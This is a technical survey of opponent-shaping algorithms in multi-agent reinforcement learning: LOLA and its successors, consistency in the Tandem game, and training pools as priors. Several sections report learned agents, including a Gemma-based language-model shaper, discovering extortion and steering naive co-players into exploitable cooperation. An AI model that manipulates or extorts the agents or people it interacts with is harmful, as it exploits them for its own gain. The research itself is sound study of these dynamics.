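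One likely reason for the difference is that LOLA can get the size of an opponent's step wrong in the prisoner's dilemma and still act well. Any learner that cooperates more when cooperation earns more reward will move in roughly the direction LOLA predicts. In matching pennies, the players have no common interest, so anything the opponent predicts better than LOLA does reduces LOLA's reward. A false model can still be useful against an adversary. In *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a learner that modelled its adversary as one of two kinds of Q-learner earned positive rewards against an adversary that was neither, while a Q-learner with no opponent model was exploited.

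### POLA: a step between policies

Zhao and colleagues designed Proximal LOLA (POLA) to remove the dependence on how the parameters encode a policy. The agent assumes that the opponent will move from its current policy π2 to

π2′ = argmax over π of [V2(π1′, π) − λ D(π2, π)],

where π1′ is the agent's own new policy, D measures how different two policies' action probabilities are, and λ sets the penalty for changing policy. The presumed opponent therefore maximises its own payoff against the agent's new policy, minus this penalty. The agent chooses its own update in the same way, while taking the opponent's predicted response into account.

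All the terms depend only on what the policies do, so different encodings give the same update, provided that each maximisation has a unique solution. The agent no longer needs to know the opponent's parameters, but it still needs the opponent's payoffs and policy. It also has to choose λ, which replaces the look-ahead rate. A naive learner that takes ordinary gradient steps is not exactly in this class.

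Solving both maximisations exactly is usually infeasible. One approximation, outer POLA, again assumes that the opponent takes a single gradient step. The other, POLA-DiCE, works from simulated play and gives the imagined opponent a fixed number of gradient steps on the penalised objective.

Zhao and colleagues tested LOLA and outer POLA in prisoner's dilemmas with different rewards for cooperation, with 20 runs in each setting. When a table of five numbers represented the policy, LOLA always learned a policy resembling tit for tat. With neural networks, it often failed to learn one when the reward for cooperation was low. When Zhao and colleagues re-encoded the table so that it could still represent every policy, LOLA never learned tit for tat. Outer POLA learned it with the original table and with neural networks, and usually with the re-encoded table.

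"Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness" also tested POLA-DiCE with networks that could remember the whole game. Agents that estimated each other's policies cooperated about as well as agents with direct access to those policies, though slightly less in the Coin Game. Pairs of POLA agents still misjudged each other, because each assumed that the other would not try to influence it.

### LOQA: a policy that follows its values

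Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, dropped the imagined learning step. Their method, Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness, uses the opponent's action value Q2(s, b), which is its expected discounted payoff from making move b in situation s. LOQA assumes that the opponent chooses its moves with probabilities

π2(b | s) = exp Q2(s, b) / Σ_b′ exp Q2(s, b′).

This formula is called a softmax. If cooperation is worth 10 points to the opponent and defection 9, the opponent cooperates with probability 0.73. The agent can raise the value of cooperating by responding well to it. If the agent raises that value by 0.1, the presumed opponent cooperates about 2 percentage points more often.

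LOQA needs no look-ahead rate because it assumes that the opponent's policy responds directly to the opponent's action values. But the agent must know or estimate those values, and the opponent must respond to them in exactly the way LOQA assumes. A fictitious player doesn't, because it always makes the move it considers best, so a small change in value has no effect unless it makes a different move the best. Tit for tat doesn't either, because it ignores its own payoffs. Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that LOQA cannot shape opponents that violate the assumption. LOQA also works only when there is a fixed list of possible actions.

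On the Coin Game's standard three-by-three grid, LOQA took two hours to train, compared with eight for POLA. Two LOQA agents earned about 0.30 points each per step, compared with 0.35 for agents that always cooperated. Against an agent that always defected, LOQA lost only 0.05 points per step. All LOQA runs passed the strictest test of reciprocity on grids up to six by six, while no POLA or M-FOS run passed it on any grid larger than three by three.

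The always-defecting agent is outside the class of opponents LOQA assumes. LOQA still did well because it uses the softmax assumption only in training. The policy it learns is similar to tit for tat, which limits losses to defectors whatever their reason for defecting.

### Advantage Alignment

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) derives a simpler update from almost the same opponent class. It assumes that every player learns to maximise its own expected payoff, and that the opponent chooses move b with probability proportional to exp(βQ2(s, b)). A larger β makes the opponent favour its best moves more strongly, and LOQA is the case where β = 1. Replacing the action values with advantages gives the same probabilities, because a move's advantage is its action value minus the average value in that situation, and subtracting the same number from every action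 value leaves the softmax unchanged.

Duque and colleagues derive an update that replaces the agent's advantage in round t, A1_t, with

A*_t = A1_t + βδ (Σ_{k<t} δ^(t−k) A1_k) A2_t,

where A2_t is the opponent's advantage in that round and δ is the discount factor. The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has recently done. If it has done well, the update reinforces moves that help the opponent, and if it has done badly, it discourages them.

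Suppose that cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 1 for the opponent, with β = 1 and δ = 0.9. If the discounted sum of past advantages is 2, A* is −1 + 1.8 = 0.8, and the agent learns to cooperate more in that situation. If the sum is −2, A* is −2.8, and the agent learns to defect more. With more than two players, the agent adds one such term for each other player, as in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026).

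The derivation ignores the denominator of the softmax. Duque and colleagues show that LOQA's shaping term has the same form apart from an extra factor, one minus the probability of the opponent's move. They also derive LOLA's update as a related product of advantages, with β as the opponent's learning rate. That proof requires the gradients of the opponent's log probabilities, for all its moves in all situations, to be perpendicular to each other and of length 1. No ordinary policy meets this condition exactly, because the probabilities of the moves in a situation always sum to 1, so their gradients cannot all be independent. The result therefore shows that the methods are similar, but not that LOLA is strictly a special case.

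In Commons Harvest, seven agents share apple bushes that stop regrowing if the agents pick them bare. Duque and colleagues tested groups of five agents trained with Advantage Alignment alongside two exploiters. On a scale where random play scores 0, the best of ten trained agents averaged 1.63, against 0.94 for the best alternative. The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma is less secure. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the published Advantage Alignment policy in any of six runs, and reproduced LOQA's in only one of three runs with the paper's settings. No code was available for the original Advantage Alignment experiment, so they rebuilt it.

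In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models with Advantage Alignment, a method several of them had helped invent. They considered LOLA impractical because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. Their version needs the other agents' advantages during training, but the trained model acts only on what it can observe in the game.

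The models averaged 2.96 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma with Advantage Alignment, close to the 3 points for constant cooperation, but 1 point without the alignment term. Piche and colleagues also trained a new model to maximise its own reward in a negotiation game against a frozen Advantage Alignment model, and it learned to cooperate. A model trained the same way against the larger GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit its opponent. Training was not fully reliable, as two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play.

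## Whether consistent assumptions repair opponent shaping

Two LOLA agents mostly cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each wrongly models the other as a naive learner. But in some other games they leave an outcome where naive learners would have stayed, and the LOLA agents end up worse off. Letcher (2018), in *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games*, attributed this partly to the false assumption about the opponent. If that were the whole explanation, LOLA agents with correct models of each other would not have the problem. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, tested this by building agents whose assumptions match.

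### The Tandem game

In these papers, each player minimises a loss. A fixed point is a set of parameters at which the gradient of each player's own loss is zero, so naive learners stay there. The fixed point is stable if the matrix of second derivatives of the players' losses is positive semi-definite, which extends the usual test for a minimum to several losses. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, prefer stable fixed points to Nash equilibria. For example, if both players' loss is xy, the origin is a Nash equilibrium, but both could lower their losses without limit by moving x and y in opposite directions.

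They illustrate LOLA's failure with two riders who face opposite ways on a tandem bicycle. The first rider pedals forwards with force x and the second with force y, and their losses are

L1 = (x + y)² − 2x

L2 = (x + y)² − 2y.

The squared term penalises the riders for working against each other, and the other term reflects that each finds it easier to pedal forwards. With s = x + y, each rider's gradient is 2s − 2, so every point with s = 1 is a stable fixed point, and naive learners settle there. The riders' total loss, 2s(s − 1), is 0 at those points, but they could reduce it to −0.5 by moving together to s = 1/2.

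Suppose both riders use LOLA with a look-ahead rate η of 0.1, which is also their real learning rate. Each expects the other to change its force by −0.2(s − 1), where s is their combined force, so each minimises (0.8s + 0.2)² minus twice its own force. The gradient is zero when 0.8(0.8s + 0.2) = 1, or s = 1.3125, where the total loss is about 0.82. Each rider pushes too hard because it expects the other to cancel a fifth of any extra push. At s = 1.3125, each expects the other to ease off by 0.0625 at the next update, but neither does. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant.

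These figures are for what Willi and colleagues call exact LOLA, which evaluates the loss after the imagined step without a Taylor approximation. With the approximation, the riders settle at s = 4/3, or at 1.25 if the update also omits the term that Foerster and colleagues left out. Raising the look-ahead rate can make the outcome much worse. At η = 0.5, an exact LOLA rider expects the other to cancel its whole push, so it pedals one unit harder at every update and never settles.

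Leaving a stable fixed point can also benefit both agents. In one of Letcher's examples, the losses are xy − y and x − xy, and the origin is a stable fixed point where both losses are 0. At η = 0.1, LOLA agents leave the origin and settle where their losses are about −0.12 and −0.07.

Letcher suspected that two false assumptions caused the harmful cases. One is that the opponent is naive. The other is that the opponent's current step will respond to the agent's current change, although the opponent can respond only at its next update.

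### Higher-order LOLA

An obvious correction is to assume that the opponent uses LOLA too. Higher-order LOLA repeats this correction. If h1ⁿ and h2ⁿ are the two agents' updates at order n, the next order is

h1ⁿ⁺¹ = −η ∇1[L1(θ1, θ2 + h2ⁿ)]

h2ⁿ⁺¹ = −η ∇2[L2(θ1 + h1ⁿ, θ2)].

In higher-order LOLA, order 0 is naive learning and order 1 is ordinary LOLA. As in level-k reasoning, when two agents have the same order, each assumes the other's is one lower than it is. Letcher tried second-order LOLA in a game much like Tandem, where the symmetric fixed point has both parameters at 5. Ordinary LOLA agents settled at about 5.28 and second-order agents at 5.23, so moving to second order removed little of the error.

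In the Tandem game at η = 0.1, orders one to four settle at s = 1.3125, 1.122, 1.190 and 1.164, and later orders approach 1.171. When the updates converge in this way, Willi and colleagues call the limit infinite-order LOLA. They prove that if the gradients of the updates converge as well, the limiting updates f1 and f2 satisfy the consistency equations:

f1(θ1, θ2) = −η ∇1[L1(θ1, θ2 + f2(θ1, θ2))]

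f2(θ1, θ2) = −η ∇2[L2(θ1 + f1(θ1, θ2), θ2)].

Each agent's assumed update for the other is then the update the other really makes.

The limit doesn't always exist. In the Tandem game, the orders converge only if η is below 3/8. At η = 0.5 they alternate between two updates, and at η = 1 the update at order n is 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + s), which grows without bound.

### What consistency changes in the Tandem game

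The consistency equations can have a solution even when the orders diverge. Suppose both riders use the same linear update, f = as + c. If one rider pushes one unit harder, the other's update changes by a, so a share k = 1 + a of the extra push remains. Substituting this update into the equations gives

2ηk² + k − 1 = 0

c = 2η / (1 + 2ηk).

At η = 0.1, the roots are k ≈ 0.854 and k ≈ −5.854. The first gives f = 0.171 − 0.146s, and the riders stop at s ≈ 1.171. At that point, pushing one unit harder reduces a rider's loss by 2 points and appears to add 2ks to it. These two effects balance, so ks = 1. Replacing k with 1/s in the quadratic gives s(s − 1) = 2η, so the total loss is exactly 4η, or 0.40.

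Consistency thus halves the harm at this look-ahead rate, but nearly all the harm remains at η = 0.01, where the total loss is 0.0425 with LOLA and 0.04 with the consistent update. Willi and colleagues prove that at any positive rate, no linear consistent update in the Tandem game preserves more than one of the stable fixed points. This disproves the hypothesis that LOLA fails to preserve these points only because its assumptions are inconsistent.

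When the consistent riders come to rest, their forecasts are correct. Each expects the other to stay still, and expects that if it eased off by one unit, the other would push 0.146 units harder at its next update. But the equations include that later response in the current step, so each rider ignores about 15% of the penalty for its own pushing. This timing error is Letcher's second false assumption, and consistency does not correct it.

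The quadratic's other root is just as consistent. It gives f = −1.171 − 6.854s, which is zero at s ≈ −0.171, where the total loss is again 0.40. Riders using this update would never settle there, because each round of updates multiplies any deviation by about −12.7. The consistency equations alone don't determine which solution to use.

Economists have met the same problem with conjectural variations, in which each player assumes that the other's action is a function of its own. The conjectures are consistent if each matches the other's actual best response. *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium* (Calderone, Chasnov and colleagues, 2023) analyses players who repeatedly revise their conjectures to match each other's. In quadratic games with one variable per player, this process has two fixed points. Either one is stable and the other unstable, or both are marginally stable. *Learning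 in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (2025) notes that two competing firms with quadratic marginal costs may have no consistent polynomial conjectures. Willi and colleagues leave open whether their own equations have a solution in every game.

### Correct forecasts without shaping

Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, proposed a method (CGD) that seemed to offer a formula for infinite-order LOLA. At each update, the two agents solve a simplified local game with a penalty on large steps. Their steps are its Nash equilibrium:

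Δθ1 = −η[∇1L1 + (∇1∇2L1) Δθ2]

Δθ2 = −η[∇2L2 + (∇2∇1L2) Δθ1].

Each player's step is a best response to the step the other player actually takes. Solving the equations by repeated substitution produces a series of the form "what I think that they think", and Schäfer and Anandkumar stated that this series would recover higher-order LOLA.

Willi and colleagues prove that the series expansion of competitive gradient descent (CGD) recovers higher orders of the look-ahead method, not higher-order LOLA. This is because a CGD agent takes the other's step as given and ignores how its own parameters might change that step. In the Tandem game, both CGD riders change their force by −2η(s − 1)/(1 + 2η), where s is their total force and η is the learning rate. The change is zero at s = 1, which violates the consistency equations. At η = 0.1, a rider that applied those equations to a CGD opponent would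 expect the opponent to reduce its force by a sixth of any increase in the rider's own, and would therefore push 0.033 units harder at s = 1.

Comparing the methods distinguishes forecasting from shaping. The table shows where pairs of riders settle at η = 0.1 and what each rider expects the other to do next. Neither rider moves at these points, so the only correct forecast is that the other will stay still.

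| Both riders use | Each expects the other to | x + y | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | Stay still | 1 | 0 |
| LOLA | Ease off by 0.063 | 1.3125 | 0.82 |
| Second-order LOLA | Push harder by 0.024 | 1.122 | 0.27 |
| Consistent LOLA | Stay still | 1.171 | 0.40 |
| CGD | Stay still | 1 | 0 |
| Soft second-order LOLA | Push harder by 0.046 | 0.954 | −0.09 |

CGD and consistent LOLA both predict the opponent's update correctly, but only CGD preserves the fixed point, so the harm that remains under consistent LOLA comes from trying to shape the opponent. Second-order LOLA uses a false model of the opponent but still does less harm than consistent LOLA.

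The last row is a variant that Letcher considered, in which the agent expects a LOLA step from its opponent but treats that step as fixed. Each rider holds back because it expects a push that the other doesn't make, and both do better than at the fixed point. Letcher also proved that, in other games where certain matrices of second derivatives are invertible, both losses fall at first when these agents leave a Nash equilibrium with a small enough learning rate.

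Giving up shaping has a cost too. In the prisoner's dilemma, CGD agents end in mutual defection.

### Training networks to be consistent

Consistent LOLA (COLA) solves the consistency equations numerically, without computing successive orders of LOLA. Two neural networks represent f1 and f2. Each takes both agents' parameters as input and outputs an update for one agent. Willi and colleagues sample many pairs of parameters, measure the difference between the two sides of each equation, and train the networks to reduce this consistency loss. They use the networks to update the agents' policies only after this training. Training requires both agents' loss functions and at most second derivatives, whereas each further order of LOLA adds higher derivatives.

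These are the consistency losses in the Tandem game:

| Look-ahead rate | LOLA | Sixth-order LOLA | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 128 | 131,072 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.5 | 12.81 | 12.35 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.3 | 2.61 | 0.66 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

At a rate of 1.0, a LOLA rider's step differs by 8 from the step it would take if it knew the other rider also used LOLA. The sum of the two riders' squared differences is 128. With sixth-order riders, each rider's step differs by 256. At low rates, higher-order updates are close to consistent, and COLA's updates closely resemble them.

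COLA was less accurate in the prisoner's dilemma. At a rate of 1.0, its consistency loss was 1.06, compared with 381 for fourth-order LOLA. But at a rate of 0.03, its loss was 0.16, compared with 0.002 for ordinary LOLA. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma experiments were therefore only roughly consistent.

### Convergence and outcomes

COLA's clearest advantage is that it converges at look-ahead rates where other shaping methods fail. Willi and colleagues prove this for a game with losses xy and −xy, a continuous game similar to matching pennies whose only equilibrium is the origin. At a rate of 2, each LOLA update multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 53, while the linear consistent update multiplies it by about 0.06. The consistent update converges at every positive rate, and faster at higher rates.

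In the Tandem game at a rate of 1.0, LOLA and eighth-order LOLA diverged, while COLA and CGD converged. But convergence doesn't guarantee a good outcome. When η = 1, the stable consistent update settles at s = 2 with a total loss of 4, whereas CGD settles at s = 1 with a total loss of 0.

COLA did better in the Ultimatum game, but only at a high look-ahead rate, which means assuming that the opponent will respond strongly. In this game, the first player offers to split $10 either equally or $8 to $2 in its own favour, and the second can reject the unequal split, leaving both with nothing. COLA was the only method that consistently reached the equal split at a high rate, while every method reached the unequal split at low rates.

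The results in the prisoner's dilemma give consistency less support. At low look-ahead rates, all the methods led to defection. At a rate of 1.0, COLA's total loss was close to the best possible, but it learned only a noisy approximation of tit for tat, while LOLA learned tit for tat itself.

### Keeping fixed points with the wrong model

Letcher and colleagues had already protected stable fixed points in another way, without correcting the model of the opponent. Their method, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), still assumes a naive opponent. It starts from the look-ahead update, which preserves fixed points, and adds LOLA's shaping term multiplied by a number p between 0 and 1. Setting p = 1 gives LOLA and p = 0 gives look-ahead. Any constant p above 0 would still push agents off fixed points, so SOS chooses p again at every update by two rules:

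- If the shaping term opposes the look-ahead update, p must be small enough that the combined update still points broadly in the look-ahead direction.
- If the agents' ordinary gradients are small, p can be no larger than their squared length, so shaping fades out near a fixed point.

LOLA with the Taylor approximation settles at s = 4/3, where the shaping term exactly cancels the look-ahead update. With the setting Letcher and colleagues used, SOS halves the shaping term at that point, so the riders move towards s = 1.

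Letcher and colleagues prove that for small enough learning rates, SOS converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough and the matrix of second derivatives is invertible there. They also prove that SOS can converge only to fixed points. The Tandem game doesn't meet the invertibility condition because its fixed points form a line. SOS still reached an average loss of 0 per rider in that game, compared with 4/9 for LOLA, over 300 runs at a learning rate of 0.1. In the prisoner's dilemma, SOS mostly learned tit for tat and had almost the same losses as LOLA, while look-ahead agents mostly defected.

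SOS therefore fixes the failure that motivated the consistency hypothesis, even though it uses the same false model as LOLA. However, its guarantees don't extend to high rates, and it diverged in the Tandem game at a rate of 1.0, where COLA converged. Fixed points can also be poor outcomes, and in the prisoner's dilemma Letcher and colleagues deliberately made shaping fade only very close to them.

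### An update for one particular opponent

COLA's model is correct only if the other agent uses the matching update. Suppose a rider using the stable consistent update with η = 0.1 meets a naive learner with the same learning rate. Their combined force soon settles at s ≈ 1.072, but at each update the consistent rider pushes 0.014 units harder and the naive rider eases off by the same amount. The consistent rider expects the naive one to push 0.014 units harder too, so its forecast has the wrong sign every time. Its own loss still keeps falling, while the naive rider's keeps rising. But an ordinary LOLA rider, whose model is correct in this case, would reduce its loss faster, by pushing 0.024 units harder at each update.

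Two COLA agents can also be mismatched if they assume different look-ahead rates or learn different solutions to the equations. The second risk may be small in simple games, since Willi and colleagues found that separate training runs on the Tandem game and matching pennies produced very similar updates. However, COLA agents predict each other correctly only because something outside the game has already matched their assumptions, as with the players who needed to share a reflective oracle. COLA's hypothesis class, like LOLA's, contains one learning rule, so it would still exclude an independently designed opponent.

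Willi and colleagues regard M-FOS, one of the methods that learn to shape opponents through prior training, as consistent in the sense that it assumes no particular learning algorithm. But M-FOS learns how to influence opponents from the learners it meets in training, so what it learns may not hold for other kinds of learners.

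## Training pools as hidden priors

A network can learn to predict or influence other agents by playing against many of them, so its designer doesn't need a list of types or a formula for how the opponent learns. But the designer still chooses the training pool, the set of co-players used in training, and this choice acts as a prior.

### How a pool becomes a prior

Suppose half the co-players in a pool cooperate with probability 0.9 in each round and the other half with probability 0.1. The network starts each game with its memory reset and is paired with a random co-player from the pool, with no label showing which kind it is. The network forecasts each of the co-player's moves, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the log loss of these forecasts.

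Half of all games open with cooperation, and in 90% of those the co-player is the more cooperative kind. The second move is therefore also cooperation in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of these games. To minimise its average log loss, the network has to match this frequency and forecast cooperation with probability 0.82. A Bayesian learner that gives each policy a prior weight of one half makes the same forecast. The network can do so without explicitly applying Bayes' rule, because the games that open with cooperation already contain the two kinds of co-player in the posterior proportions, 9 to 1.

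Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, give the general argument. If policy ρ_k makes up a share p_k of the pool, the training sequences follow the mixture ξ(x) = Σ p_k ρ_k(x). For a network that gives sequence x the probability π(x),

average log loss of π − average log loss of ξ = Σ ξ(x) ln(ξ(x)/π(x)).

The right-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between ξ and π, which is zero only if the two are equal. In the ideal case, the trained network therefore makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian learner whose prior is the pool's distribution. It adapts to each co-player by in-context learning, using its memory of the current game while its weights stay fixed. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an early version of the argument and states explicitly that it assumes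 realizability.

The proportions in the pool matter most early in a game. After an opening defection, the network above forecasts cooperation with probability 0.18. If the more cooperative kind made up 90% of the pool, the same defection would leave the two kinds equally likely, and the forecast would be 0.5.

More data from the game cannot make up for a kind of co-player missing from the training pool. If the original network meets a co-player that alternates between cooperation and defection, the ideal forecast gives cooperation a probability of 0.5 before each cooperation and 0.82 before each defection. The loss averages about 1.2 nats a round however long the game lasts, compared with 0.69 for always forecasting one half.

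The argument extends from prediction to action. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) compared trained networks with exact Bayesian agents on prediction tasks and on bandit problems, where an agent chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The networks behaved like the Bayesian agents, and their internal computations were similar enough that each system could approximately simulate the other.

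A network that maximises its reward against a pool should therefore learn the best response to that pool. The best response to the earlier mix of *tit for tat*, *always cooperate* and *always defect* is *probe*, which does badly against copies of itself. Adding those copies to the pool would change the best response again.

### Where real networks depart from the ideal

For the argument to hold, the pool must cover the opponent, the network must be able to represent the Bayesian predictor, and training must find that predictor. Genewein and colleagues call the second condition realizability too, but it concerns the network's capacity, so a network can meet it even when the pool omits the opponent.

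Training on a finite set of games can also produce the wrong predictor. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) notes that the training loss is lowest when the network reproduces the distribution of its recorded sequences. A co-player can make about a million different sequences of moves in 20 rounds, but a set of 1,000 games contains at most 1,000 of them. A large enough network could memorise those and give all the others probability zero. Generating new games throughout training makes memorisation much harder.

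Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, bound the remaining error for a simplified transformer that learns to estimate functions from examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average squared gap between its predictions and the ideal Bayesian ones is at most

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

where m is the number of features the network learns, N the number of training prompts, p the number of examples in each, d the dimension of an example, and α a measure of smoothness. A larger network reduces the first term but needs more data to keep the second one small. The theory assumes that the examples in a prompt are independent, whereas a co-player's moves can depend on everything that has happened in the game. It also takes the test functions from the same mixture as the training functions.

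Guarantees of this kind usually hold on average over the training distribution, as *Learning to Infer* (2026) states for its own. A network can therefore meet one and still predict rare co-players poorly. Suppose its average excess loss is 0.01 nats a game, and all of that loss comes from one kind of co-player that makes up 0.1% of the pool. Its excess loss against that kind is then 10 nats a game.

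Real networks can also outperform the ideal Bayesian predictor on tasks outside the pool. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on linear functions, each defined by a direction in ten-dimensional space. They restricted the pool to directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. If the true direction lies outside the pool, a Bayesian predictor with this pool as its prior can at best choose the nearest direction inside it. When the pool extended to less than about 120°, the transformers performed well only on directions inside it. With wider pools, they performed well on every direction, including those outside the pool.

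In ten dimensions, a pool that extends to 120° already contains about 94% of all directions, so generalising from it to the rest is less impressive than it sounds. But networks whose pool extended to only 45°, less than 1% of all directions, already generalised somewhat, doing better than the Bayesian estimator on directions almost opposite the centre of the pool. Goddard and colleagues point out that this success comes from the networks' failure to fit the Bayesian solution. It also depends on the excluded tasks being linear, like the training tasks. Opponents need not share any such structure, so training on a diverse pool gives less assurance of generalisation to new opponents.

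A prompt can't reliably make up for a gap in the pool either. In 2025 experiments by Genewein and colleagues, networks first learned to predict tosses of coins with every possible bias. They then had to predict a coin whose bias was either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. No prompt produced optimal predictions, because a series of tosses leads the network to expect one particular bias and can't make it split its expectation between two. Changing the weights could solve the problem.

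*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) trains a network to infer the prior from related datasets placed before the task, which makes the prior adjustable. The network closely matched the ideal predictor when the new prior came from the range it had trained on. The realizability assumption then applies to that range of priors rather than to a single prior.

### Learned descriptions of opponents

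Before large sequence models became common, researchers often trained a separate network to describe the opponent. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2021) introduced LIAM, which compresses the agent's own observations and actions into a vector. During training, a second network uses this vector to reconstruct what the other agent saw and did. After training, the agent no longer needs access to the other agent's observations and actions. In a cooperative navigation game, LIAM reconstructed the other agent's actions with more than 90% accuracy after ten steps.

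The opponents in each game followed one of ten fixed policies, all equally likely, and the evaluation used the same ten. The results therefore show how well LIAM distinguishes opponents it was trained with. Papoudakis and colleagues left the case of co-players that learn alongside LIAM to future work.

### Learning to shape other learners

A pool can also consist of learners, and a network can then discover how to influence them. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a meta-game in which each move is the choice of a policy for a whole episode. After each episode, the co-player updates its policy by its own learning rule, and the paper's method, M-FOS, chooses the agent's next policy. In the matrix games, this continues for 100 updates. M-FOS then adjusts its own weights to increase the total reward from all the episodes.

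Unlike LOLA, M-FOS needs no formula for the co-player's learning rule and can plan for more than one update, but it learns on a slower timescale than its co-players.

Against naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS discovered extortion, a type of policy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one extortionate policy cooperates with these probabilities:

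| Previous round | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Mutual defection gives each player 1 point a round, and the extortioner's average gain above that is three times the other player's, whatever the other player does. If the other player always defects, both get 1 point a round. If it always cooperates, it gets about 1.91 and the extortioner gets about 3.73. A naive learner that changes its play to raise its own payoff therefore learns to cooperate, even though most of the benefit goes to the extortioner.

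The same M-FOS algorithm can produce an exploiter or a cooperator, depending on the pool of opponents it trains against. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS agents learn to exploit naive learners and to reciprocate with each other. To make training between M-FOS agents more stable, Lu and colleagues start with a pool of naive learners and gradually replace them with other M-FOS agents.

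*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) simplified M-FOS into Shaper, which uses a single recurrent network. The network needs memory of the current episode to reward or punish recent moves, and of earlier episodes to track how the co-player is learning. Shaper keeps its memory across episodes and resets it only at the end of a series.

The algorithm allows any distribution of co-players, but the main results are for naive learners. In a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper earned 22.4 points an episode and its co-player 21.5, while two baselines that used naive learning earned about 6 each. M-FOS earned 15.5 and its co-player 23.9. In the Coin Game, however, Shaper earned 4.6 while its co-player lost 3.4.

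### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports the first experiments on opponent shaping with language-model agents. Its method, ShapeLLM, replaces Shaper's recurrent memory with text. Before each move, the shaper's prompt gives the last pair of moves and the number of times each outcome has occurred, including in earlier episodes. Both the shaper and its naive opponent started from Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, and chose each action by producing a single token.

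Each series had five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner updated its weights after each episode and the shaper only after all five. The table shows average payoffs per round after training. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the shaper received 6 points instead of 3 for mutual cooperation.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
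| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In chicken, each player wants the other to swerve, but both do very badly if neither swerves. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare is safer. The shaper got its preferred outcome in chicken. In the stag hunt, it led the pair to hunt the stag together, whereas 90% of the runs without a shaper had settled on hares.

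In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the shaper went beyond extortion. It led its opponent to keep cooperating while earning only 0.10 points a round, although always defecting would have guaranteed the opponent at least 1. A learner that compared its payoff with what constant defection would earn could escape, so the size of the shaper's gain probably depends on how this particular opponent learned.

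The researchers also varied the opponent's initial probability of choosing the first action, from about 0.25 to 0.75, and shaping still worked. But they trained a new shaper for each of these opponents and adjusted some of its training settings. Each shaper then played its evaluation games against the naive learner it had trained with. The experiments show that the training method works for several opponents, but not whether one trained shaper can influence an unfamiliar learner.

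### Cooperation from a mixed pool

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removed the separation between fast, naive learners and slow shapers. Each agent is a recurrent network that plays both roles. It adapts to its co-player within a game through in-context learning, and its weights change more slowly from game to game.

Each agent plays half its training games against another learning agent. In the other half, it plays against a policy defined by the same five parameters as in the original LOLA experiments, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Games last 100 rounds, and the agent gets no label identifying its co-player. In each round, each player earns 1 point for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector earns 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1.

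Weis and colleagues tested two training algorithms. In advantage actor-critic (A2C), each agent adjusts its policy to increase its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. In predictive policy improvement (PPI), a network learns to predict the agent's observations, rewards and actions. The agent uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead, makes actions with higher simulated payoffs more likely, and retrains the network on the resulting games.

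Over ten random seeds, agents trained by either method learned to cooperate with each other. Two changes to the set-up each led to mutual defection instead:

- **Labels:** the agents received the exact parameters of each random policy, or a marker showing that the co-player was another learner.
- **No random policies:** the agents trained only against another learner. For PPI, this change also replaced the initial training data, which had come from games between random policies, with random sequences of actions.

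The random policies mainly make agents work out which kind of co-player they are facing, which the labels make unnecessary. They don't teach cooperation directly, since in a long game only about 7% of them give a higher payoff to an agent that always cooperates than to one that always defects.

Weis and colleagues tested the explanation in stages, mainly with PPI. They trained an agent only against random policies, and it learned to identify its opponent during the game and move towards a best response. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen agent, because the frozen agent cooperated more in response to the incentives it faced.

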